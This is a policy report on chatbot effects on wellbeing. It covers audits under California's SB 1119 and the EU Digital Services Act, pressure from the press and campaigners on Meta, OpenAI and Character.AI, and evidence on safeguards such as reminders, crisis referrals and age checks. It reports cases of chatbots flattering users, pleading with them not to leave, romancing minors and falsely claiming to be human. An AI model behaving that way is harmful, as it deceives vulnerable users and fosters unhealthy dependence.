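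Until someone runs such a study, benchmarks are most useful for finding specific faults, such as a chatbot begging users not to leave. We can object to that without a year-long trial, but an overall wellbeing grade is much harder to defend.

### Labels, standards and professional advice

Several groups are turning test results into grades and certificates. The ImpactBench team publishes an "AI Nutrition Label" for each model, which MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents as a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses. One comparison gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, although their scores are 0.71 and 0.69 and Claude is better at avoiding sycophancy. Unlike the grams of sugar on a food label, an overall grade depends on how much weight its designers gave to sycophancy compared with, say, legal advice.

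The labels have some political support. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who calls them a shared tool for regulators and citizens. Building Humane Technology also plans a "Humane AI" certificate for products that meet its principles. Adoption seems limited so far. The group's sponsorship page mentions one production codebase that runs HumaneBench.

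In 2020, the engineers' association IEEE published a technical standard on wellbeing, IEEE 7010. It recommends that developers identify who a system affects, choose indicators of those people's wellbeing, collect data before and after release, and use the results to improve the system. This is close to what critics want chatbot companies to do. But the standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark, and no major chatbot company appears to have announced that it follows the standard.

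Companies have been more interested in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI risks, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it has a system for identifying and handling risks. A company with a well-documented system could pass even if its chatbot flatters every user.

Professional bodies have mostly advised the public and urged companies to act. In 2025 the American Psychological Association published health advisories on teenagers' use of AI and on chatbots used for mental health. It advised people not to substitute chatbots for qualified care, and called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence and for better long-term research. The association can't make companies follow this advice, but clinicians can use it immediately, and a court might consider it when deciding what a reasonable company would have done.

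Voluntary certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck the sites every year. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of those checks. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking safe.

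### The audits in Adam's Law

California will require audits of how large operators treat children. Under SB 1119, an independent auditor must report whether the operator has established policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Perjury requires knowingly stating something false. The clause should therefore deter an auditor from covering up a violation, but it does little to stop one from doing a superficial check and reporting it honestly. The audit also checks compliance, not children's wellbeing, so an auditor could correctly certify that an operator had taken every required measure even if its users had become lonelier.

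The public will see little of the results. The state attorney general can obtain a report from the operator only "for cause", and must then keep it confidential. The best evidence of cause may be in the report itself, so the attorney general will probably have to rely on complaints, lawsuits and journalists to justify a request.

Earlier drafts required much more disclosure, according to the summaries of successive versions on CalMatters. Auditors would have had to send every report to the attorney general within 90 days, and from 2028 the attorney general would have published a yearly report on the audits. In one round of amendments, legislators added the sworn certification and removed the yearly report. They later removed the requirement that auditors send every report to the attorney general.

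| | Early drafts of SB 1119 | Final SB 1119 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the audit report | The attorney general, automatically | The attorney general, on request for cause | The European Commission and a national regulator, automatically |
| What the public sees | A yearly report on the audits | Nothing required | The audit report, with confidential parts removed |

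Confidentiality may make staff speak more frankly to auditors, since their words won't appear in the press. But the yearly summary could have protected that frankness by leaving out their names and any trade secrets. Without the summary, parents can't tell which operators did badly, and researchers can't check whether audits lead to safer products.

### What auditors need to see

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, is the closest precedent. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including serious harm to mental wellbeing, and pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accounting firms, had to judge whether platforms had assessed these risks properly, even though there was no agreed way to measure wellbeing.

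The law was not written with chatbots in mind. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the law's threshold. But rules for search engines are better suited to requests for information, such as a question about hotels, than to private conversations about subjects like a marriage.

To find out how a chatbot affects people, auditors would need records that neither testers nor users can see.

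| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Samples of real conversations | How often the chatbot flatters, pleads or misses a crisis in ordinary use |
| A/B test results, including for versions never released | Whether the company rejected a safer version because fewer people came back |
| Internal targets and usage figures | What managers reward, and how the heaviest users fare |
| Training signals and a dated list of changes | Which change came before a shift in behaviour |

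Auditors need a large sample of conversations. If they read n randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 conversations with no failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, or three million conversations in every billion. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations with no failures. Auditors would therefore need software to pick out risky conversations, and would also have to read some it didn't flag to learn what it misses.

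Unreleased experiments matter because a company may stop research when it dislikes the results. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped an internal study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. An auditor with the data could have judged which account was right.

Outside researchers also need a list of the changes a company makes to its product during a study. For the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to show thousands of consenting users a different feed and found little effect on their political attitudes. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking system during the experiment, which may have affected the comparison. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, described the academics'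 arrangement with Meta as "independence by permission".

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the company may not hire the auditor again after a harsh report. Under a 2011 FTC settlement, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor of its privacy practices. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's controls were working effectively. By then, Facebook had known for more than a year that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users.

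The Digital Services Act has rules meant to limit this conflict of interest, although the platform still chooses its auditors. They can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept fees that depend on the result.

Good experimental evidence supports changing who chooses and pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories ordinarily hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

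California could do something similar by charging operators a fee and assigning their auditors. Rechecking the audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney, because two experts may disagree about whether a reply was flattery. Rechecking would work better for facts such as whether notifications to children were turned off.

### Protecting the people in the data

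A conversation with a chatbot can contain someone's diagnosis, affair or suicidal thoughts. Removing the name does little to protect a person who has described their job, town and divorce. But if companies withheld the data from all outsiders to protect privacy, only the companies would know how their products affect users.

The Digital Services Act deals with this by vetting researchers. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks that the law covers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a large platform's internal data. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose an alternative. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access even to public data.

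Auditors can often run their analysis on the operator's computers and take away only totals, such as the share of goodbyes that the chatbot answered with a plea to stay, instead of the conversations themselves. The operator can also withhold totals for very small groups, which might identify someone. This protects users well, but the auditor must be able to check that the data are complete. Facebook once gave researchers a dataset that mistakenly left out about half of its American users, and they worked with it for months before anyone noticed.

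Auditors sometimes have to read whole conversations, and consent is the best basis for doing so. Nguyen and colleagues used donated conversations, analysed them with AI models on their own computers so that no other company received them, and paraphrased every quotation. Donors may differ from other users, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to volunteer. An auditor could estimate how much this matters by comparing donors' totals with those of other users.

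## What have campaigners, the press and users changed?

Press stories, campaigns and user complaints have changed several chatbots within weeks. A journalist may need only a leaked document, while auditors need a company's cooperation or legal authority. Companies seldom admit which pressure made them act, so the order of events is often the best evidence of what caused a change.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

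On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say allowed them "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them. Because Meta itself linked the removal to Reuters' questions, this is strong evidence that press pressure caused the change.

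According to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, a Meta spokesperson later blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the guidelines and said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. But Reuters had reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved the guidelines, which makes the spokesperson's explanation less convincing.

Senators soon demanded answers. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, or to have romantic conversations with them. It announced parental controls in October and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The Reuters story prompted these changes, but politicians were also pressing Meta by the time it acted, so we can't tell what the story would have achieved alone.

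The same day, Reuters reported that a 76-year-old man, cognitively impaired since a stroke, had died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be a real woman. The public anger was mostly about children, as were Meta's changes, and the company had not changed its rules allowing romantic role-play with adults.

### Which pressure moved Character.AI and OpenAI?

Dates help to separate the possible causes of other changes.

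| Change | What came before it | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds break reminders and plans an expert advisory group (4 August 2025) | Complaints about the April update and press reports of delusions | Plausible, but OpenAI also had its own evidence of harm |
| OpenAI releases the less validating GPT-5 (7 August) | The same complaints and reports | Moderate |
| OpenAI promises parental controls (26 August) and launches them with distress alerts (29 September) | The Raine family's lawsuit, filed on 26 August | Strong on timing |
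| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors (29 October) | Lawsuits, press reports, the FTC's inquiry and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors | Strong for outside pressure in general, weak for any one source |

OpenAI announced its break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit can't explain them. The company had also planned an advisory group before the lawsuit, so the case doesn't fully explain the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members OpenAI named in October. The council can only advise, and OpenAI says it remains responsible for its own decisions.

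The best evidence of change in GPT-5 is that OpenAI had added the kind of sycophancy test it lacked in April. In August it announced that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies in that test from 14.5% to under 6%. People who posted screenshots of absurd flattery in April probably deserve some credit for the test, though OpenAI might have added it anyway.

Character.AI said the ban was a response to news reports and questions from regulators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) instead presents it as following several lawsuits, and a company being sued has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs. Minors also made up less than a tenth of Character.AI's users by its own count, which made the ban easier to adopt.

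### From ballot measures to Adam's Law

Campaigners in California turned public concern into legislation, but they disagreed about how much compromise to accept. Early drafts of SB 243, the state's 2025 chatbot law, would have required outside audits and banned rewards that encourage children to use a chatbot more. *California Is Cracking Down on 'Companion Chatbots' With This New Law* (Rumage, 2025) reports that legislators removed both provisions after negotiations. The trade association TechNet later told the Assembly committee that the audits were removed "following industry engagement", which is strong evidence that the industry influenced that change.

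As the bill weakened, the trade association CCIA dropped its opposition and backed it, CalMatters (2025) reports. Child-safety groups turned against it, and Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the state's paediatricians withdrew their support. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Most of its protections for minors applied only when an operator knew a user was a minor, which gave operators a reason not to find out.

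These groups preferred AB 1064, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Newsday reports that technology companies had argued the bill would deprive children of useful products such as AI tutors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom's stated reason resembled the industry's argument, but the bill was broad enough that he could have reached that view without lobbyists.

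Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the legislature. California lets voters pass laws directly if enough of them sign a petition, and the group proposed a ballot measure that would add bans on children's use of some AI products. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would prevail.

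In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included age checks, a ban on advertising targeted at children, and yearly independent audits. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that building trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Steyer said he would use any strategy that got protections into law.

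Other campaigners objected to both the measure's text and how it was negotiated. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which Tech Oversight California and CITED, a technology policy group, argued that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and left out emotional distress. CITED's John Bennett also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, and that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the measure limited families' ability to sue.

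By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure, and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with the youth-led group Encode. In March a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. Meanwhile, legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.

The threat of a ballot measure probably made companies more willing to negotiate. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless it was amended, but praised it for keeping the subject in the legislature. But Newsom promised to work on a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064, so California might well have passed something without the ballot campaign.

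Child-safety groups disagreed less about SB 1119 than they had about SB 243. The committee listed none of them as opponents in July 2026, and Common Sense Media supported the bill. The Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute would not support it unless legislators borrowed from New York's stricter bill. The teachers' union CFT wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children.

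### Who has an interest in the rules?

Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the talks over SB 1119. She writes that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill's requirements because it doesn't allow users under 18. OpenAI eventually supported the law, a year after arguing that state AI laws would burden companies and cause confusion. Its president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that opposed such laws.

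Amba Kak, a former adviser to the FTC, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so they try to take "the driver's seat" instead. Rules that companies support can still be good. But the industry coalition had objected to punitive damages and to the bill's definition of "sycophantic", and the final law drops punitive damages for families and describes flattery in plainer words. Committee staff had also suggested clarifying the definition, so industry pressure alone doesn't explain that change.

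Large companies may also gain from rules that small competitors can't afford. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the committee that annual risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. The state accountants' society wanted accountants exempt from the new regulations for auditors, arguing that this kind of work already fell within their profession.

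Campaigners have their own interests. Common Sense Media had been working with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024, which gave its critics another reason to distrust a private deal. Lawyers who publicise families' cases usually take a share of any damages, so they benefit from a broad right to sue. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against the text of a bill, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

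### A model bill for adults too

Most American chatbot laws do little for adults. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), written on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, offers legislatures an alternative, a model bill that covers all chatbots and users of every age. Dozens of organisations endorse it, including the National Farmers Union and National Nurses United.

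The bill would stop companies from using conversations to choose or personalise advertisements. That would outlaw OpenAI's practice of matching ads to the topic of a chat, and so weaken the incentive to keep people talking. Companies would also need adults' consent before training models on what they typed, and could not give worse service to those who refused.

Every provider would have to assess its chatbot for the risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use, and serious harms such as suicide attempts, and publish information about the results at least every three months, using measures the attorney general chooses. But the duty to switch off features that create an unreasonable risk would apply only to minors, so an app could still plead with an adult not to leave.

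The definition of emotional dependence is also broad, covering people whose words or behaviour indicate that a chatbot is a primary source of emotional support or social connection. A housebound man with no visitors could meet it even if the chatbot made him less lonely. Such breadth matters less for a published statistic than it would for a ban, but a company could still improve its figures by turning such people away.

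### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also push a company towards a warmer, more validating product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on Reddit and X, and within about a day Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. A week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" with small touches such as "Good question". It said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

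The protests clearly caused these reversals, since OpenAI said it was responding to users' feedback. It is harder to judge how much they influenced GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November and described as warmer by default. OpenAI credited users for the added warmth too, but it was also under the commercial pressure that led to its Code Orange in October.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could choose it, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Its newer models were warmer by then, and keeping a model at the centre of several lawsuits would have been hard to defend.

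### Informed preference or dependence?

Many protesters had ordinary reasons to be angry. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, the study of the protests, analysed 1,482 social media posts and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o. Denying users a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. A novelist who prefers one model's prose and objects when it disappears overnight isn't necessarily dependent on it. In Ibrahim's experiment, just over half of people chose the flattering chatbot without knowing which was which, so habit alone doesn't explain a taste for warmth.

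However, distress at losing a chatbot can also be a sign of emotional dependence. Kirk's trial suggested that people can want a chatbot more while liking it less, so the strength of a protest is a poor guide to how much good the product was doing. GPT-4o may also have shaped the preferences people were defending. Altman said in an interview that month that some users had asked for ChatGPT's old "yes man" manner because nobody else had ever supported them, which could be grounds for restoring it or for concern.

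A user's preference for GPT-4o is informed if she knows that it tended to agree with her too readily, has tried its replacement for a month and still prefers the old model. A company needs a good reason to override that preference. If she can't sleep or work until the model returns, she is probably dependent on it. The same person can have an informed preference and be dependent, and a company can't tell the two apart from angry posts written in the first week. OpenAI could have learned more by asking users a month later to compare the models without labels.

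Both readings support giving people notice and time to adjust, which OpenAI failed to do in August. Only informed preference gives a company much reason to keep the old model, and the company still has to weigh that preference against harm to other users.

Protests also give a lopsided picture of public opinion. People who lose an AI companion know what they have lost, but people whose delusions would have grown under the old model don't know that the change protected them, so they don't campaign to keep it.

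### Fast, but easy to undo

Campaigns and press stories work much faster than legislation. Meta announced new restrictions for teenagers about two weeks after the Reuters story, whereas the main duties in Adam's Law take effect nearly two years after the Raines sued. Publicity can also affect details that no law mentions, such as one character's claims to be human.

But vivid cases get the most publicity. Most of the changes at Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI concerned children, sex or suicide. If a chatbot leaves millions of adults slightly less satisfied with their friends, journalists have very little to photograph or quote. Exposure also depends on evidence becoming public, and a company that fears leaks may write less down.

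A company can undo a voluntary change at any time, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5's tone warmer eight days after releasing it. Campaigners can make this harder by demanding specific public promises. If a company promises parents that its chatbot won't flirt with children and then quietly drops the safeguard, a state attorney general can sue it for deception, even if no law required the safeguard.

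## Do the required safeguards work, and what do they cost?

All twelve state companion chatbot laws require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, but no published trial seems to have tested whether either requirement leaves users better off. Researchers know more about some other safeguards, but their findings don't always support the rules legislators chose.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

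New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine, on the theory that remembering this makes people less attached. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this theory in an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. They also fear that reminding isolated people that their only confidant is a machine will make them feel more alone. MSUToday (2026) reports that the two want researchers to find out how reminders affect dependence and which wording is best.

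Neither researcher tested reminders, but related experiments are somewhat reassuring. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who learned after a chat that their counsellor was an AI lowered their average rating of its support from 7.12 to 6.61. People who knew from the start still reported less stress afterwards, though it might have fallen without the chat. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another study in which disclosing feelings for 25 minutes helped people whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. People can evidently benefit from support they know comes from an AI, but a reminder that interrupts a conversation while they are distressed may affect them differently.

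UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes researchers who think reminders could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. One clear notice at the start should be enough for most of those users. The same researchers found that building real-world relationships reduced dependence the most among people who had become attached. This gives some support to a different kind of prompt proposed by Shi and colleagues, which encourages users to take the same worry to a friend or relative, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

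### Break prompts and time limits

A reminder every three hours would miss most of the people studied so far. Even the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, who became more dependent, averaged less than half an hour a day. California's two-hour daily limit for minors would probably not affect minors with similar habits. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their use has changed are better signs of dependence than session length. A prompt triggered by a sharp rise in use might therefore reach more people in trouble, though it would also reach people using a chatbot more for ordinary reasons, such as studying for an exam.

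No trial has tested break prompts on chatbot users, so the nearest evidence comes from gambling. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. About 0.7% stopped after a plain message, and 1.4% stopped after one that added, among other things, that few people play that long.

Strict limits have a mixed record too. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed billions of hours of play and found no sign that heavy play had fallen. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among children. Ambrose expects children to get round chatbot limits by opening extra accounts or borrowing someone else's.

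She also rejects the idea that chatbots are addictive, and the three-week trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games gives her view some support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 22% of the chatbot group continued after the trial ended, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

A better argument for limiting sessions is that chatbots may drift into unsafe behaviour in prolonged conversations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), which promotes a federal bill, warns of this, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. But this risk depends on the length of a conversation, not on total use for the day, so starting a new one might reduce it without making the child stop using the chatbot.

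### Crisis referrals

When a user first mentions suicide, chatbots now very reliably refer them to help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 models for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, and the models gave a referral in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. In earlier tests of five companion apps, described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, more than half of the replies to crisis messages were unhelpful or risky. The two sets of tests covered different products, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to the new laws.

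The simulated user in Nepal's study then declined help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first, averaging 0.01. Eight of the 17 models stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a model, the newer version stopped sooner.

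A model that stops repeating the referral isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini rarely asked once the user had changed the subject. However, models that stopped repeating the referral sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Crisis training teaches laypeople to connect the person with someone else instead. The audit involved no real people, so it can't show which approach leads more of them to get help. It also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add.

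Most state laws require only a referral, so all 17 models would probably satisfy them. The differences that could matter most are in how the models respond after the referral. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes another failure, in a model called OLMo, that a check for referrals could miss.

Many people don't follow a referral. On the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, fewer than 10% of people whose self-test shows severe suicidal thoughts go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied 1,222 such people who had little inclination to make contact. They randomly gave them either general advice or a message addressing their own reason for holding back. Among those who finished, 35.7% of people given general advice and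 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline.

Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ask what is stopping someone from seeking help. The models did this in only 2% of the replies that urged someone to seek help. The Dutch result is a reason not to expect too much from asking, although a chatbot can discuss an obstacle at length, while the website showed a fixed text. Both Dutch groups clicked far more often than ordinary visitors did. This may be partly because they had volunteered for a study, but the simple choice at the end of the trial between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", may also have helped. The direct connection to a helpline in Adam's Law is similar.

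People who do reach a helpline seem to benefit. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* reports that suicides fell further below the expected number in the ten states where calls to the American crisis line rose most. In an American study summarised in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. Chatbot referrals therefore probably help some people, but counting referrals will greatly overstate how many.

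### Limits on memory

California and New York restrict what a chatbot may remember about a minor, but studies of adults give little reason to expect this to prevent attachment. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of memory on attachment over four weeks. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had summaries of earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

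Google has an interest in this result because it sells chatbots that remember their users, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance, and Kirk's team independently reached a similar conclusion. Akbulut's trial also found that personal disclosures increased slightly faster among people whose chatbot had a memory, even though they didn't report sharing more. That is an argument for limiting memory to protect privacy.

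Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory between sessions in emotional conversations, because they think familiarity speeds up attachment. Akbulut's team designed its trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller effect on attachment. For now, the stronger argument against memory is that it can increase sycophancy.

### Limits on simulated emotion

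A colder manner reduces attachment, at least in adults. But warmth made no measurable difference to people's health in Kirk's trial, so the trial supports limits on warmth only if attachment is bad in itself or leads to harm later.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) provide rare evidence on children in *I am here for you*. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored his ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was kind but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children more often preferred the first version and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5), while parents chose the second more often than their children did. Children who preferred the first version had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children.

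The paper describes the two styles as similarly helpful, but the children rated the plainer one lower on average (3.88 versus 4.29), a wider gap than for trust. Children may therefore find a plainer manner somewhat less helpful. The children also only read the conversations, so the results can't show whether they would have become dependent. A ban on simulated feelings would most affect the children who like such displays most. These children may most need protection, but they may also have the fewest people to turn to instead.

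### Parental controls and age checks

Few parents have used parental controls on social media. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's controls, when the app had about 20 million American teenage users. Protective defaults, like those in Adam's Law, apply even if parents do nothing. Ambrose nevertheless prefers parental controls to fixed limits because parents know their own children. She opposes requiring companies to collect logs of children's conversations because some teenagers ask chatbots about sexuality or health when they don't feel safe asking at home.

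Rules for minors also require operators to find out who is a minor. Ambrose describes the main methods. Asking users their age is easy to falsify, while checking identity documents is more accurate but reveals the user's identity. Methods in between use software to estimate age from a face or from behaviour. ChatGPT uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, and an adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with a selfie.

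Even accurate age estimation misclassifies many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, a tenth of them minors, and correctly classifies 95% of each group. It will give 500,000 minors the adult version and 4.5 million adults the children's version. The operator can catch more minors by setting a stricter threshold, but more adults will then have to prove their age. Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for the age estimation company Yoti. According to Yoti's reports, this is the share it correctly judged to be under 25, so a site using that threshold would also have to ask many adults in their early twenties for proof of age.

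Storing identity documents creates a further risk. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age. Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead, which parents could switch on once for a whole device. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines an "age signal" as machine-readable information on whether a user has reached 18. A signal like this can protect privacy well because the chatbot company doesn't need a name or a photograph, but it will be wrong if a child borrows an adult's phone or a parent never sets it up.

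### Studies of adults, rules for children

Supporters of strict rules argue that children need protection before better studies are available. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, told the US Senate that the urgent risks are already clear from decades of research on adolescent development. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* draws on reports linking social media, games and addictive design to depression, lost sleep and attention problems in children.

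This is a reasonable basis for caution, since trials in adults can't show that a safeguard is useless for a 13-year-old. But legislators need more than this to choose specific safeguards. Knowing that teenagers are sensitive to social approval gives some reason to restrict flattery, but very little reason to prefer a two-hour limit to a four-hour one. Safeguards that nobody has tested may still work well.

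### What users and companies could lose

The safeguards may most seriously harm isolated people who lose a source of comfort. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes intense grief among Character.AI users when they lost access to a chatbot. According to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), a sanction meant to protect children harmed a different group, chatbot users vulnerable to mental and relational crises. Ambrose adds that more than 122 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals, and that a chatbot is available at any hour.

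In *From bans to recalls*, Bernstein (2026) replies that proposed bans cover only children and only chatbots that simulate human companionship, so they work like product recalls, which let a product return once its maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a recall normally follows evidence of a particular defect, while these bans would cover a whole category, including products that nobody has shown to be harmful. But the reply works well for narrower rules, such as one against chatbots claiming to love teenagers, because a chatbot can follow that rule and still comfort a teenager.

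Industry groups also predict damage to education. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, thinks New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. Companies could avoid most of this damage, because a chatbot can teach fractions without flattering pupils or discussing feelings. Loose drafting creates harder cases. A study assistant might break the rule on unprompted remarks about feelings by acknowledging that an assignment is frustrating before the pupil says so.

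Compliance costs weigh most on small companies because many of these costs don't depend on the number of users. If assessments and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, that is 50 cents per user for an app with a million users and a twentieth of a cent for one with a billion. Ambrose warns that differing state laws will add to the expense. California reduces the burden on small companies by requiring audits only of large operators. Bernstein argues that common rules also protect careful companies from losing users to less careful competitors, but that doesn't justify paperwork that leaves the product unchanged.

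### Free speech

When a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. A state defending a ban on flattery or simulated affection could also have too little evidence, because most of the experiments involved adults.

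The Garcia ruling did not decide whether this strict test applies to chatbots. States can also argue that they are regulating a product's design. That argument is fairly convincing for push notifications, but much less so for New York's rule against outputs framed as the chatbot's opinion, because that rule singles out a kind of statement. Ambrose expects challenges to time limits as well, because they restrict access to speech. She objects that bans for minors also burden adults who can't verify their age or don't want to give up their anonymity.

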